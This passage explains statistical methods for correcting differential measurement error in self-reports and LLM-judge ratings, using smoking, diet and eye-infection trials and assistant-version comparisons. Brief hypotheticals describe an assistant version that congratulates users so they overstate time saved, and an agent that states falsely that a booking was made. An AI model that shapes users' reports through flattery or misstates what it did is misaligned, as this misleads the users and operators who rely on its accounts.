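It is easiest to see what cancels when the outcome is an amount, such as the hours per week that an assistant saves. Suppose reports follow a straight line on average:

F = a + bY + noise

Y is the number of hours the user really saved and F is the number the user reports. The constant a is what someone who saved nothing would report on average, and b is how much the report rises with each extra hour saved. The noise varies from user to user and averages zero. Accurate reports would have a = 0 and b = 1.

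Suppose a is 1 hour, b is 0.6, and version A really saves its users 2 hours a week while version B saves 3. A's users then report 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 hours on average, and B's users report 2.8. When the operator subtracts one average from the other, a cancels, leaving 0.6 hours, which is the true difference of one hour multiplied by b. An operator who has estimated b can divide by it to recover the true difference.

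Now suppose version B ends each session by congratulating the user on the time saved, and this raises a to 2 hours for B's users only. They report 3.8 hours, the reported difference is 1.6, and dividing by b gives 2.7 hours instead of 1. Even if B saved no more time than A, its users would report an extra hour. In general, the difference between the average reports is

b_A·(Y_B − Y_A) + (a_B − a_A) + (b_B − b_A)·Y_B

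where Y_A and Y_B are the true averages. The first term is the true difference on a changed scale, and the other two are differential error. Assigning users to versions at random does not remove them. Randomisation makes the groups alike before they use the assistant, but the congratulations change how people report afterwards.

The operator can still recover the true averages by converting each version's reported average separately, which gives (2.2 − 1) / 0.6 = 2 hours for A and (3.8 − 2) / 0.6 = 3 hours for B. This requires calibration data from users of both versions.

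Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, illustrates the stakes with a trial of iron supplements in 430 pregnant women. Women who took the supplement had 6.9 grams per litre more haemoglobin at delivery than women who took a placebo. Nab simulated 50,000 smaller trials with this true effect and added hypothetical measurement errors:

| Error added | Average estimated effect (g/L) | Trials that miss the effect | Trials that find an effect when there is none |
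|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 20% | 5% |
| Random error in both groups | 6.9 | 38% | 5% |
| Random error, and readings 5% too high in both groups | 7.2 | 37% | 5% |
| Random error, and readings 5% too high in the supplement group only | 13.3 | 0.1% | 48% |

When both groups' readings are 5% too high, the estimated effect is also 5% too high. When only one group's readings are too high, the 5% applies to that group's whole haemoglobin level of about 127 grams per litre, which adds an error of more than 6 grams per litre to the estimated effect. Errors that differ between groups can therefore create an apparent effect where none exists, as they did in almost half of the simulated trials, whereas errors that are the same in both groups cannot.

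### Calibrating without an exact check

Nab estimates a and b by comparing the fallible measurement with an exact one in people who have both. No exact check exists for hours saved, but the operator could get a rough figure for each user by asking them to do a random selection of their tasks without the assistant, then comparing how long tasks take with and without it. A user's figure for one week could be far off because some tasks take longer than others, but it would be right on average.

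Treating this rough figure as exact would make b look too small. Suppose users' true savings and the errors in one week's figure each have a variance of 1. Half of the variation in the figure is then noise unrelated to the reports, and a regression of reports on the figure gives a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6. An operator who divided the reported difference of 0.6 hours by 0.3 would conclude that version B saves 2 more hours than A.

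A second week's figure solves this problem. Keogh, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, estimate the slope as

b = Cov(F, M) / Cov(M₁, M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are two unbiased measurements of the same person and M is their average. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated to each other and to the errors in the report, they drop out of both covariances. The numerator is then b times the variance of Y, and the denominator is the variance of Y. In the example, 0.6 / 1 gives the correct slope. Repeated measurements can therefore replace an exact check, provided that each is right on average and the true value stays the same between them.

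Keogh and colleagues apply the method to a randomised trial in which some older people with high blood pressure received help to eat less salt. They use data from 751 participants, who recalled what they had eaten in the past 24 hours and gave urine samples at 9 and 18 months. Urine contains only about 86% of the sodium people eat, so they divide each urine reading by 0.86 before treating it as an unbiased measure of intake.

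The two groups misreported differently. On the analysts' transformed scale, b was 0.80 for people on their usual diet and 0.49 for people on the low-salt diet, while a was 0.29 and 1.53, respectively. If both groups had followed the same line, differences this large would have occurred by chance only about 2% of the time.

The consequences were milder than one would expect from these numbers. The two lines cross close to the average intake of the low-salt group, so a person who ate that much salt would have reported nearly the same amount in either group. In simulations based on this trial, wrongly assuming equal errors biased the estimated effect by at most 7%, partly because the method also used the urine tests directly. But when the self-reports were precise and at least half of the participants had urine tests, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 85% of the time.

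Self-reports add less information when the analyst allows the groups' errors to differ. In one set of simulations, both groups misreported in the same way, and 100 of 1,000 people had urine tests. The tests alone gave 11.3% of the precision that testing everyone would have given. Adding everyone's self-reports raised this to 14.9% if the analyst assumed equal errors, but only to 12.1% if the analyst allowed them to differ. More reliable reports would add more information, and Keogh and colleagues estimate that averaging four days' recall per person would make the reports about as reliable as one urine test. With reports of that quality and errors that differed between the groups, 100 tests and 900 further reports were equivalent to about 157 tests.

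Keogh and colleagues suggest that equal errors across groups are more likely when participants have little contact with the people running the programme, or when the programme does not directly target the behaviour that people report, as with coupons for healthier food. By the same reasoning, users of two assistants that differ only in response speed may well misreport alike. This is harder to assume when one assistant is friendlier or describes its own work more favourably.

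### Two versions with yes-or-no reports

Reported success rates follow a line of the same form, p = f + J·θ, where the false-positive rate f replaces a and Youden's J replaces b.

Suppose the operator of the quit-smoking assistant releases a warmer version B. The true quit rate is 20% with version A and 18% with version B. Sensitivity is 95% for both, but smokers find it harder to admit failure to the warmer version, so the false-claim rate f is 10% for A and 20% for B. The reported quit rates are then 27% for A and 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 33.5% for B. Version B looks 6.5 points better although it is 2 points worse. The true difference contributes −1.7 points to this 6.5-point gap, and the extra false claims contribute 8.2.

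The operator now tests a random 400 users of each version. Combining all 800 results gives an f of 15.1% and a J of 0.80. The table compares what happens when the operator applies these pooled error rates to both versions, applies A's error rates to both, or gives each version its own:

| | Version A | Version B | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True rate** | 20.0% | 18.0% | −2.0 |
| **Reported rate** | 27.0% | 33.5% | +6.5 |
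| **Corrected with A's error rates** | 20.0% | 27.6% | +7.6 |
| **Corrected with pooled error rates** | 14.9% | 23.1% | +8.1 |
| **Corrected with separate error rates** | 20.0% | 18.0% | −2.0 |

No shared Rogan–Gladen correction can put the versions in the right order, because subtracting the same f from both reported rates leaves their difference unchanged, and dividing by a J between 0 and 1 makes it larger. The corrected difference also looks precise. With 10,000 users per version, the 95% interval for B's supposed lead runs from about 6.5 to 9.8 points. Subtracting the pooled average error from both rates, as prediction-powered inference would with λ = 1, leaves the false lead at 6.5 points.

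Using separate error rates for each version gives the right order on average, but the order from a single set of tests may be wrong. With 400 tests per version and the most precise estimator from the previous section, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 2.0 points. The operator would rank the versions correctly about five times in six, and the 95% interval would usually include zero. The operator would need about 4,400 tests of each version for an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 2 points.

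Pooling the tests is risky even if a first check finds no difference in error rates. If B's f were only 2.1 points higher than A's, the difference would hide B's lower quit rate. With 400 tests per version, the estimated difference in f has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the operator would probably miss a gap of that size.

### Reusing error rates between language models

Developers who use one language model to grade others have a strong incentive to share the judge's error rates across models, since every new set of human labels costs money. Fiedler tested this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two other models acted as judges, reading each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and deciding whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer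 key showed which answers were correct.

Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then applied them to both models' answers to the rest. This imitates a developer who has labels for an established system and none for its challenger. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

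| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw judgments favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled that model's lead. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates did not fit Gemma. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. For the second judge, J was 0.53 and 0.18, and the shared correction was wrong in the same direction. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but Gemma's J was so low that the interval was useless. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead.

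Fiedler proposes that developers report ΔJ, the difference between the two models' values of J, with a confidence interval. An interval far from zero is a sign that the models should not share error rates. In biology, for example, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. Sharing error rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Mistral Large's interval for ΔJ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

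ΔJ also misses an important kind of differential error. J is only the slope of the line, so two versions can have the same J and different values of f. Suppose the true quit rate is 20% with both versions of the assistant, but B's users are 10 points more likely to claim success, whether or not they have quit. If Se and f are 85% and 10% for A, they are 95% and 20% for B. J is 0.75 for both, so ΔJ is zero, but the reported quit rates are 25% for A and 35% for B.

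Something similar happened on Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ included it. The shared correction inflated Gemma's lead from a true 1.2 points to 20.8. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both. These comparisons need labelled answers from each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

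The errors in this study come from model judges, and users may be more consistent across versions of an assistant. An operator can find out only by testing users of both versions.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Once the operator has tests from both versions, it may also want to adjust for differences in age or in how heavily people smoked. The simple formulas can do this only by splitting the tests into ever smaller groups. **Multiple imputation** avoids this by treating the true outcomes of untested users as missing data. It fills them in many times with plausible values and analyses each completed data set in the ordinary way.

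Edwards (2013), in *Methods to Account for Outcome Misclassification in Epidemiology*, tried the method on a trial of acyclovir, a drug meant to stop herpes infections of the eye from returning. The data covered 308 patients who took either the drug or a placebo for a year. They noted symptoms in weekly diaries, and eye specialists also examined them, so every patient had both a report and a reference measure. Edwards kept the specialists' diagnoses for 91 randomly chosen patients, set aside the other diagnoses, and checked how well several methods could reproduce the result from the full data.

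The imputation worked as follows:

1. Among the 91 patients, fit a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from the patient's own report, treatment group, age, sex and number of earlier infections. To allow for differential error, add a term that lets the same report mean different things in the two groups.
2. Draw a new set of regression coefficients at random from the range that the data support. This carries forward the uncertainty of having only 91 diagnoses.
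3. Use those coefficients to calculate each remaining patient's probability of a recurrence, then draw a yes or no with that probability. The 91 patients keep their real diagnoses.
4. Compare the drug and placebo groups in the completed data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 40 completed data sets.
6. Average the 40 results. Their variance is the average variance within a data set plus slightly more than the variance between data sets.

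In the quit-smoking example, each user who reports quitting has about a 70% chance of having quit. If step 3 filled in the likeliest outcome instead of drawing at random, it would mark all of these users as abstinent and return the uncorrected 27%. The random draw marks about 30% of them as smokers, which is the correct share.

Edwards measured the drug's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a recurrence with the drug divided by the odds with the placebo. A value below 1 means the odds of a recurrence were lower with the drug.

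| Data and method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of all 308 patients | 0.62 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| Self-reports of all 308 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Diagnoses of the 91 only | 0.57 | 0.20 to 1.59 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.60 | 0.24 to 1.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.62 | 0.26 to 1.53 |

Maximum likelihood finds the odds ratio and error rates that make all the reports and diagnoses most probable. It takes one step instead of many, but analysts usually have to program it themselves. The estimates in the last two rows are based on the assumption that both groups had the same error rates. When Edwards allowed the rates to differ, the estimates were 0.62 for multiple imputation and 0.59 for maximum likelihood, with slightly wider intervals.

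Self-reports hid most of the drug's apparent benefit. Patients on the drug reported only about half of their diagnosed recurrences and those on placebo about 30%, though the difference is uncertain. Underreporting this large would pull the odds ratio towards 1 even if it were equal in both groups. The greater underreporting in the placebo group made the drug look even less useful.

The corrected estimates are closer to 0.62 than we should expect from 91 diagnoses. Their intervals run from about 0.25 to 1.5, and a different random sample of 91 patients could have produced quite different estimates. The reports narrowed the uncertainty only about as much as 20 more examinations would have, because diaries that miss most recurrences are weak evidence of who had one.

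Edwards's simulations are better evidence, with 10,000 artificial data sets for each of 15 combinations of error rates and sample sizes. Both methods removed nearly all the bias unless the verified group was very small. They detected real effects more often than an analysis of the verified cases alone when sensitivity was 60% or 90%, but not when it was 30%. In most combinations, however, the uncorrected estimate had the smaller average squared error. With 300 or 1,000 patients, its greater precision often outweighed its bias. That advantage shrinks as samples grow, so bias is the main concern for an operator with tens of thousands of users.

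An operator who uses this method to compare versions A and B must include the version in the regression. Otherwise the regression treats a claim of success as equally likely to be true for both versions, when it is true 70% of the time for A and 51% for B. The imputed quit rates would be about 17% for A and 21% for B, which again puts the versions in the wrong order.

Repeated surveys raise the same issue, since people may misreport differently at three months than at twelve. Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2014) handle this in *Regression Analysis for Differentially Misclassified Correlated Binary Outcomes* by verifying a subsample at several of the follow-ups.

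### Do verified trials find smaller effects?

Some evidence suggests that differential error does little harm in practice. If smokers who receive a digital programme exaggerate their success more than smokers in the control group, trials that rely on self-reports should find larger effects than trials that test people. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of eHealth Smoking Cessation Interventions*, compared the two kinds of trial. Their results, converted here to ratios of quit rates, were similar:

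| Follow-up | How trials measured quitting | Trials | Participants | Quit rate relative to control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Biochemical test | 4 | 1,375 | 1.57 | 1.16 to 2.10 |
| 3 months | Self-report | 7 | 10,117 | 1.75 | 1.16 to 2.61 |
| 6 months | Biochemical test | 7 | 2,195 | 1.30 | 0.98 to 1.72 |
| 6 months | Self-report | 6 | 17,616 | 1.36 | 0.95 to 1.97 |

Ho, Jabir and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of gamification on smoking cessation*, reached a similar result for programmes with game elements such as points and leaderboards. Across 15 trials with 5,075 participants, these programmes raised quit rates in the first six months by a factor of 1.91. The effect did not differ significantly between verified and self-reported outcomes (p = 0.15). The researchers could not make this comparison for longer follow-ups because only one of those trials relied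 on self-reports.

Fang and colleagues take their finding as support for digital programmes that are too large for everyone to be tested, though they still recommend tests for groups prone to false reports. The estimates are imprecise, which makes the finding less reassuring. At three months, the self-report trials' effect was 1.12 times that of the verified trials, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with self-reports exaggerating the relative quit rate by 80% or understating it by a third. Results also varied far more among the self-report trials than chance would explain, so their average is a poor guide to any particular programme.

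The two sets of trials also differ in ways other than their use of tests. At three months, the self-report trials were about four times as large on average. They may have studied different programmes and smokers, or compared the programmes with different alternatives. If the programmes in the verified trials were more effective, for example, that could hide exaggeration in the self-reports.

Even when two groups misreport at the same rates, their reports can give the wrong ratio between outcomes. Suppose a programme doubles the true quit rate from 10% to 20%, and both groups have the error rates of the running example. The reported rates would be 18.5% and 27%, a ratio of only 1.46, because false claims add proportionally more to the smaller rate. For the reports to show the correct ratio of 2, 22.5% of those still smoking in the programme group would have to claim falsely that they had quit,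 compared with 10% in the control group. A self-report trial can therefore show the right ratio because two large errors offset each other, and they may not do so in the next trial.

Comparisons across trials can show whether self-reports exaggerate effects on average, if there are enough trials and they are otherwise alike. To learn whether the two groups in one trial misreported differently, researchers have to test people in both groups, as in the salt and eye studies, and they have to test enough of them. If the IndigeQuit trial draws its random 10% from all participants, it will test only about 32 to 35 smokers in each group at the final follow-up. With false-positive rates (f) near 10%, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups' rates would extend about 14 points in either direction.

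## What cannot be determined when few reports are verified

Every correction so far has relied on tests, but an operator may have only a handful of them, or none. Without tests it is back to one equation with three unknowns. Even if the operator somehow knew that 95% of abstainers report quitting, it would still have to guess how many smokers make false claims. These three guesses fit the reported 27% equally well:

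| True rate θ | False-positive rate f | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.4% | 18% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 70% |
| 28% | 0.6% | 99% |

Collecting more reports cannot show which row is right, because all three predict a reported rate of 27% at any sample size. More reports do reduce ordinary imprecision, but that is a different problem. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) argues for treating the two problems separately and adds that data are never enough without assumptions about the population and the sampling.

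A quantity that the data do not identify can still have **bounds**, the lowest and highest values that the data and the assumptions allow. If Se is 95% and the reported quit rate is 27%, the true rate can be at most 28.4%, because f cannot be negative. The lower bound is zero, because an f of 27% would mean that nobody had quit.

### Thirty checks without an error

Suppose the operator tests users until it has found 30 who still smoke, and all 30 had admitted it. The estimated f is zero, so with Se at 95% the corrected rate is 28.4%. But if f were 10%, a sample of 30 smokers would contain no false claims about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error give a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, or 10% here. The true rate could therefore be from about 20% to 28%.

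More tests would narrow the eight-point range. To reduce it to one point, the operator would need about 225 verified smokers, none of whom had made a false claim.

Sensitivity would be even less certain. A random sample with 30 smokers would include only about eight abstainers. If all eight had reported quitting, sensitivity could still be as low as 69%, and the true rate as high as 39%. Counting the abstainers directly would also leave the true rate uncertain, because eight out of 38 gives a 95% interval from 11% to 36%.

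Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns about the same problem when a language model replaces human graders. If the model agrees with human graders in all 30 checks, prediction-powered inference treats the model's grades as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to each group's labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

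Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and its guidelines recommend at least 30 for each system version. With 15 to 50 labels, the estimate of λ, the weight PPI++ gives to the judge's ratings, is too noisy to trust. The software therefore pulls λ towards a value that depends on how often the judge appears informative when the labels are resampled. At 20 labels, this value counts as much as the ordinary estimate.

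To test the method, Arawjo simulated system versions of equal quality, a biased judge, and 15, 30 or 80 human labels. A well-behaved significance test should find a false difference in 5% of such comparisons. The table shows how often nine corrected tests did so:

| How the simulation chose cases for labelling | Average false-alarm rate | Rate in each test's worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4% to 5.3% | 10% to 12.5% |
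| Not at random | 4.7% to 6.3% | 18% to 59% |

Without correction, the average was 15% to 17%. The worst results under random labelling are not alarming. Arawjo ran each of about 2,000 settings only 200 times, so even a perfect test would reach about 11% in some setting by chance, though chance cannot explain a result of 59%.

An operator cannot tell whether non-random labelling does serious harm in their particular setting, even if it appears almost harmless on average. These tests also compare versions, so a bias that affects both versions equally can cancel out, but it would not cancel out in an estimate of a single success rate.

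Choosing at random which items to label makes a small subsample trustworthy, but estimates from it are still imprecise. Arawjo calculates that if a judge's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, adding 300 of those scores to 30 human labels provides only as much information as adding 17 more human labels.

### Checking only the people who claim success

Smoking trials usually test only people who say they have quit. In the running example, testing a random sample of these people would show that 70% of the claims are true. Since 27% of users make the claim, 19% of all users have quit and say so. This share equals θ·Se, so it is a lower limit on the true rate.

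The upper limit is much weaker. Nobody tested the 73% of users who did not claim success, and all of them could have quit, so the bounds on θ run from 19% to 92%. The tests show that 8% of all users make false claims, but f is the share of smokers who make them, and the number of smokers is unknown. f is about 10% if 19% of users have quit, and 16% if half have.

Outside knowledge of sensitivity can close most of this gap. If at least 89% of abstainers report quitting, as the pooled smoking studies suggest, the true rate is at most 19% / 0.89, or about 21%. So for a quit-smoking programme, checking only the claims of quitting adds little uncertainty.

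Checking only the positive reports leaves the success rate much more uncertain when most successful users stay silent. In the earlier thumbs example, 5% of users who succeeded and 1% of those who failed pressed thumbs up. Checking every thumbs up would show that 1% of all users had succeeded and pressed the button. The true success rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

Claim-only checks can work well for comparing two versions of a system. Each version's verified rate is θ·Se, so if sensitivity is the same for both, the ratio of the verified rates equals the ratio of the true rates, however many false claims each version receives. In the previous section's example, where the warmer assistant doubled the rate of false claims, the verified rates would be 19.0% for version A and 17.1% for version B, correctly showing B's rate as 10% lower. The method fails if one version makes successful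 users more likely to report back, for instance by sending reminders.

### Tests that never come back

Even this limited check requires people to return their tests. *Automated Tobacco Cessation Intervention for Parents in Pediatric Primary Care* reports a trial in which six children's clinics offered 408 parents nicotine patches and gum, a telephone quitline and coaching. Six other clinics gave 409 parents usual care.

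A year later, 89 parents in the treatment group claimed to have quit. Only 40 of them returned a test, which confirmed 34 of the claims and left 49 parents' claims unchecked. In the control group, 69 parents claimed to have quit, but only 31 returned a test, which confirmed 26 of the claims and left 38 unchecked. Another 41 parents in each group never answered the survey.

For the main result, the researchers counted everyone without a confirmed claim as a smoker, which gave quit rates of 8.3% and 6.4%. Without that rule, the possible rates depend on what one is willing to assume. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions above it and adds another:

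| Assumption added | Treatment group | Control group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test results are correct | 8.3% to 98.5% | 6.4% to 98.8% | −90.4 to +92.2 |
| Parents who said they smoke do smoke | 8.3% to 30.4% | 6.4% to 25.7% | −17.3 to +24.0 |
| Parents who did not answer the survey smoke | 8.3% to 20.3% | 6.4% to 15.6% | −7.3 to +14.0 |
| In each group, untested claims are true no more often than tested ones | 8.3% to 18.5% | 6.4% to 14.1% | −5.8 to +12.2 |
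| Untested claims are true equally often in both groups | 8.3% to 18.4% | 6.4% to 14.1% | +2.0 to +4.3 |

Under the first three assumptions, the programme could have lowered the quit rate by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 14. These bounds ignore sampling error, so a trial with a thousand times as many parents and the same proportion of missing tests would have the same bounds.

The fourth assumption is easy to defend, since smokers have more reason to avoid a test, but here it narrows the bounds only slightly. One-directional assumptions like this can be more informative in other settings. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies one to early COVID-19 data, where people who got tested were probably more likely to be infected than those who did not. That assumption was enough to show that the disease killed a larger share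 of infected people than flu does.

The fifth assumption determines the sign. It has some support, because in each group 44.9% of claimants returned a test and about 15% of those tests failed. But the untested parents may differ between the groups in ways that the tested parents do not. For example, a parent who had received free patches and coaching might find it harder to admit a relapse.

The trial's own checks on missing tests also treat the two groups alike. Counting every untested claim as false gives an odds ratio of 1.34. The odds ratio is 1.38 if every untested claim is counted as true, and also 1.38 if untested claims are assumed to be true as often as tested ones. All three 95% intervals include 1, so sampling error leaves the sign of the effect uncertain even under the fifth assumption.

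The result changes easily if the share of untested claimants who had quit differs between the groups. If 8 of the 49 untested claimants in the treatment group had quit and none of the 38 in the control group had, the programme's benefit would be statistically significant. If instead 9 of the 38 had quit and none of the 49 had, the control group would have the higher quit rate.

One further analysis did find a significant benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.94. It also counted parents as having quit if they claimed abstinence but still used nicotine products, which can make a saliva test misleading. Because 48% of the treatment group had used such products, compared with 16% of the control group, the unverified claims it counted came mainly from the group that had been offered the patches.

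A survey can have both missing and wrong answers. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) accounts for both in one calculation for ten European countries by setting an upper limit on the chance that the survey misclassifies someone as poor or not poor.

### Setting limits on the error rates

An operator without tests can also assume limits on reporting error. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that a quantity can often be bounded even when data errors leave it unidentified. For example, if at most a share λ of all reports are wrong, the true rate is within λ of the reported rate.

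*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) places limits directly on the chance of each kind of error, which lets the analyst use more of what is known about how people misreport. Molinari applied the method to a survey in which people reported their type of pension plan. The appendix to *Skip sequencing* (2008) explains that some limits on the overall share of errors are equivalent to limits on how often each group reports correctly.

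For yes-or-no reports the calculation is short. If f is between f_min and f_max, and Se is at least Se_min, then the true rate lies between

(p − f_max) / (1 − f_max) and (p − f_min) / (Se_min − f_min)

as long as the reported rate lies between f_max and Se_min. With a reported rate of 27%, different assumptions give these bounds:

| Assumption | Bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
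| Nobody falsely claims success | 27% to 100% |
| No successful user fails to report it | 0% to 27% |
| At most 10% of all reports are wrong | 17% to 37% |
| At most 10% of abstainers and 10% of smokers misreport | 19% to 30% |
| f is between 5% and 15%, and Se is at least 89% | 14% to 26% |

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests taking such limits from earlier studies, administrative records or theory. The last row uses figures from the smoking trials. Its range is wide but excludes the raw 27%, so an operator who trusts those trials can conclude without any tests that the reported rate is too high.

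Wrong limits are dangerous because the reports may not reveal the mistake. An operator that assumes nobody makes false claims gets a lower bound of 27%, above the true value of 20%, however many reports it collects.

Limits on error rates are easier to defend than limits on how many reports are true. Suppose the operator assumes that at most 5% of the users who do not report quitting have actually quit. That share is 1.4% in the running example, but it would be 7.7% if 60% of users had quit and the error rates were the same. The assumption therefore rules out a 60% quit rate before the operator has seen any data. Assuming that sensitivity is at least 95% allows any quit rate. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* restricts sensitivity instead of predictive value for this reason.

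Differences between user groups can also bound the true success rate. Suppose heavy smokers, who make up three quarters of users, report an 18.5% success rate, and light smokers report 52.5%. Let f be the share of people still smoking who claim success, and Se the share of abstainers who do. If f and Se are the same in both groups, and Se is greater than f, each group's reported rate must lie between f and Se. So f is at most 18.5% and Se is at least 52.5%, which puts the overall true rate between 10% and 51%. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives such bounds. They require no tests, but they assume that heavy and light smokers misreport at the same rates.

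When the operator does have tests but the tests make errors, the data may again give only bounds on Se and f. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the true rate can then only be bounded too. It also shows that some pairs of Se and f values cannot occur together, so combining the most extreme Se with the most extreme f makes the bounds wider than necessary.

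### Limits taken from a few labels

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, steady the estimate when human labels are scarce by restricting Se and f to set ranges. Within those ranges, they estimate Se, f and the true rate together by maximum likelihood. The ranges could come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they come from 75% credible intervals calculated from the same few labels.

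On simulated and real evaluation tasks, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that also treated all cases alike. A version that split cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were fewest.

This method introduces bias when the ranges miss the true error rates, as 75% intervals often will. If the two intervals were independent, both would contain the true values only about 56% of the time. With 30 verified smokers and no false claims, the method would restrict f to between 0.4% and 6.5%, which excludes the true 10%. If Se is 95%, the corresponding quit rates run from 23% to 28%, which excludes the true 20%. Shen and colleagues accept such bias in exchange for less random error. That can be reasonable when the aim is a low average error over many evaluations, but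 it doesn't suit an operator who needs a reliable range for a single quit rate.

### A second imperfect measure

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect measures can sometimes replace a perfect one. The quit-smoking operator might ask someone who lives with each user whether the user still smokes.

Reports from users and their relatives are not enough to determine the true rate in a single group of users. The two reports sort users into four categories, whose shares give only three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the true rate and two error rates for each measure. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) shows which prevalences remain possible in such a case, using two tests that disagreed on about 9% of people.

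Hui and Walter's solution was to use two groups with different true rates. The data then give six numbers for six unknowns, provided the error rates are the same in both groups. The two measures must also err independently. For example, among people who still smoke, the relative must be no more likely to answer falsely when the user has made a false claim.

Under these assumptions, the measures agree more often than chance only because both respond to the true outcome. Within a group, the covariance between them is θ(1 − θ) times the product of their J values. Between the groups, each measure's average differs by its own J times the difference in true rates. Dividing a group's covariance by the product of the two differences removes both J values and leaves

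θ(1 − θ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

where θ is that group's true rate, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the rates of the two groups. Doing this for each group gives two equations for the two true rates. The operator must also assume that both measures are better than guessing, or a solution with success and failure swapped would fit equally well.

The method's weak point is its assumption that relatives' errors are independent of users' errors. Suppose 10% of heavy smokers and 50% of light smokers have quit, and relatives correctly confirm 80% of those who quit and wrongly confirm 10% of those who did not. If the assumption holds, the method recovers the true overall quit rate of 20%.

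Now suppose that users who make false claims often persuade their relatives, who back up half of those claims. Relatives' overall error rates stay the same. The method then estimates a true rate of 25% and an f of 4.3% instead of 10%, because it treats the shared mistakes as evidence that the claims are true. The six estimates fit the six numbers perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the error.

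Shared mistakes are likely in a dialogue system. For example, if the agent's closing message makes a false statement about a booking, a user and a language model that both read it may make the same error. A third measure would identify the true rate in a single group, since there would then be seven numbers for seven unknowns, but its errors would also have to be independent.

### Knowing how users respond

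Prior knowledge can also fill the gap. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover a system's true quality from thumbs up and thumbs down alone. They assume that every vote is honest but that dissatisfied users vote more often. For each topic, the operator knows how many people voted and how many votes were positive, but not the true success rate or the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. There are again too few equations, here two for three unknowns.

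They tested several solutions on answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set in which GPT-4 had scored each answer. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a success, which made the true success rate 62.5%. They simulated votes in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. The unadjusted share of positive votes was 26%.

Bayesian models with weak priors (vague starting assumptions) missed the true rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. Another model was built on the assumptions that roughly 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to vote, with a generous margin around both figures. Its estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. When Morandi and Viswanathan varied the strength of the selection, this model's estimates missed the true rate by 4 to 13 points.

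The simulation favoured these assumptions because it drew the share of satisfied users who vote from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is the assumed 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote, the informed model was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that did not exist, while the simple share of positive votes was off by only 2.5 points.

A real operator would have to estimate how likely satisfied users are to vote and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to do so. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend calculating both figures from the vote rates on a dashboard, provisionally assuming that about half of all interactions succeed. Under that assumption, if 5% of interactions get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, then 10% of satisfied users vote and dissatisfied users are twice as likely to. They argue that this is not circular because the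 priors are wide and half is close enough to the true success rate for most products.

But the same counts fit very different systems:

| True success rate | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 50% |

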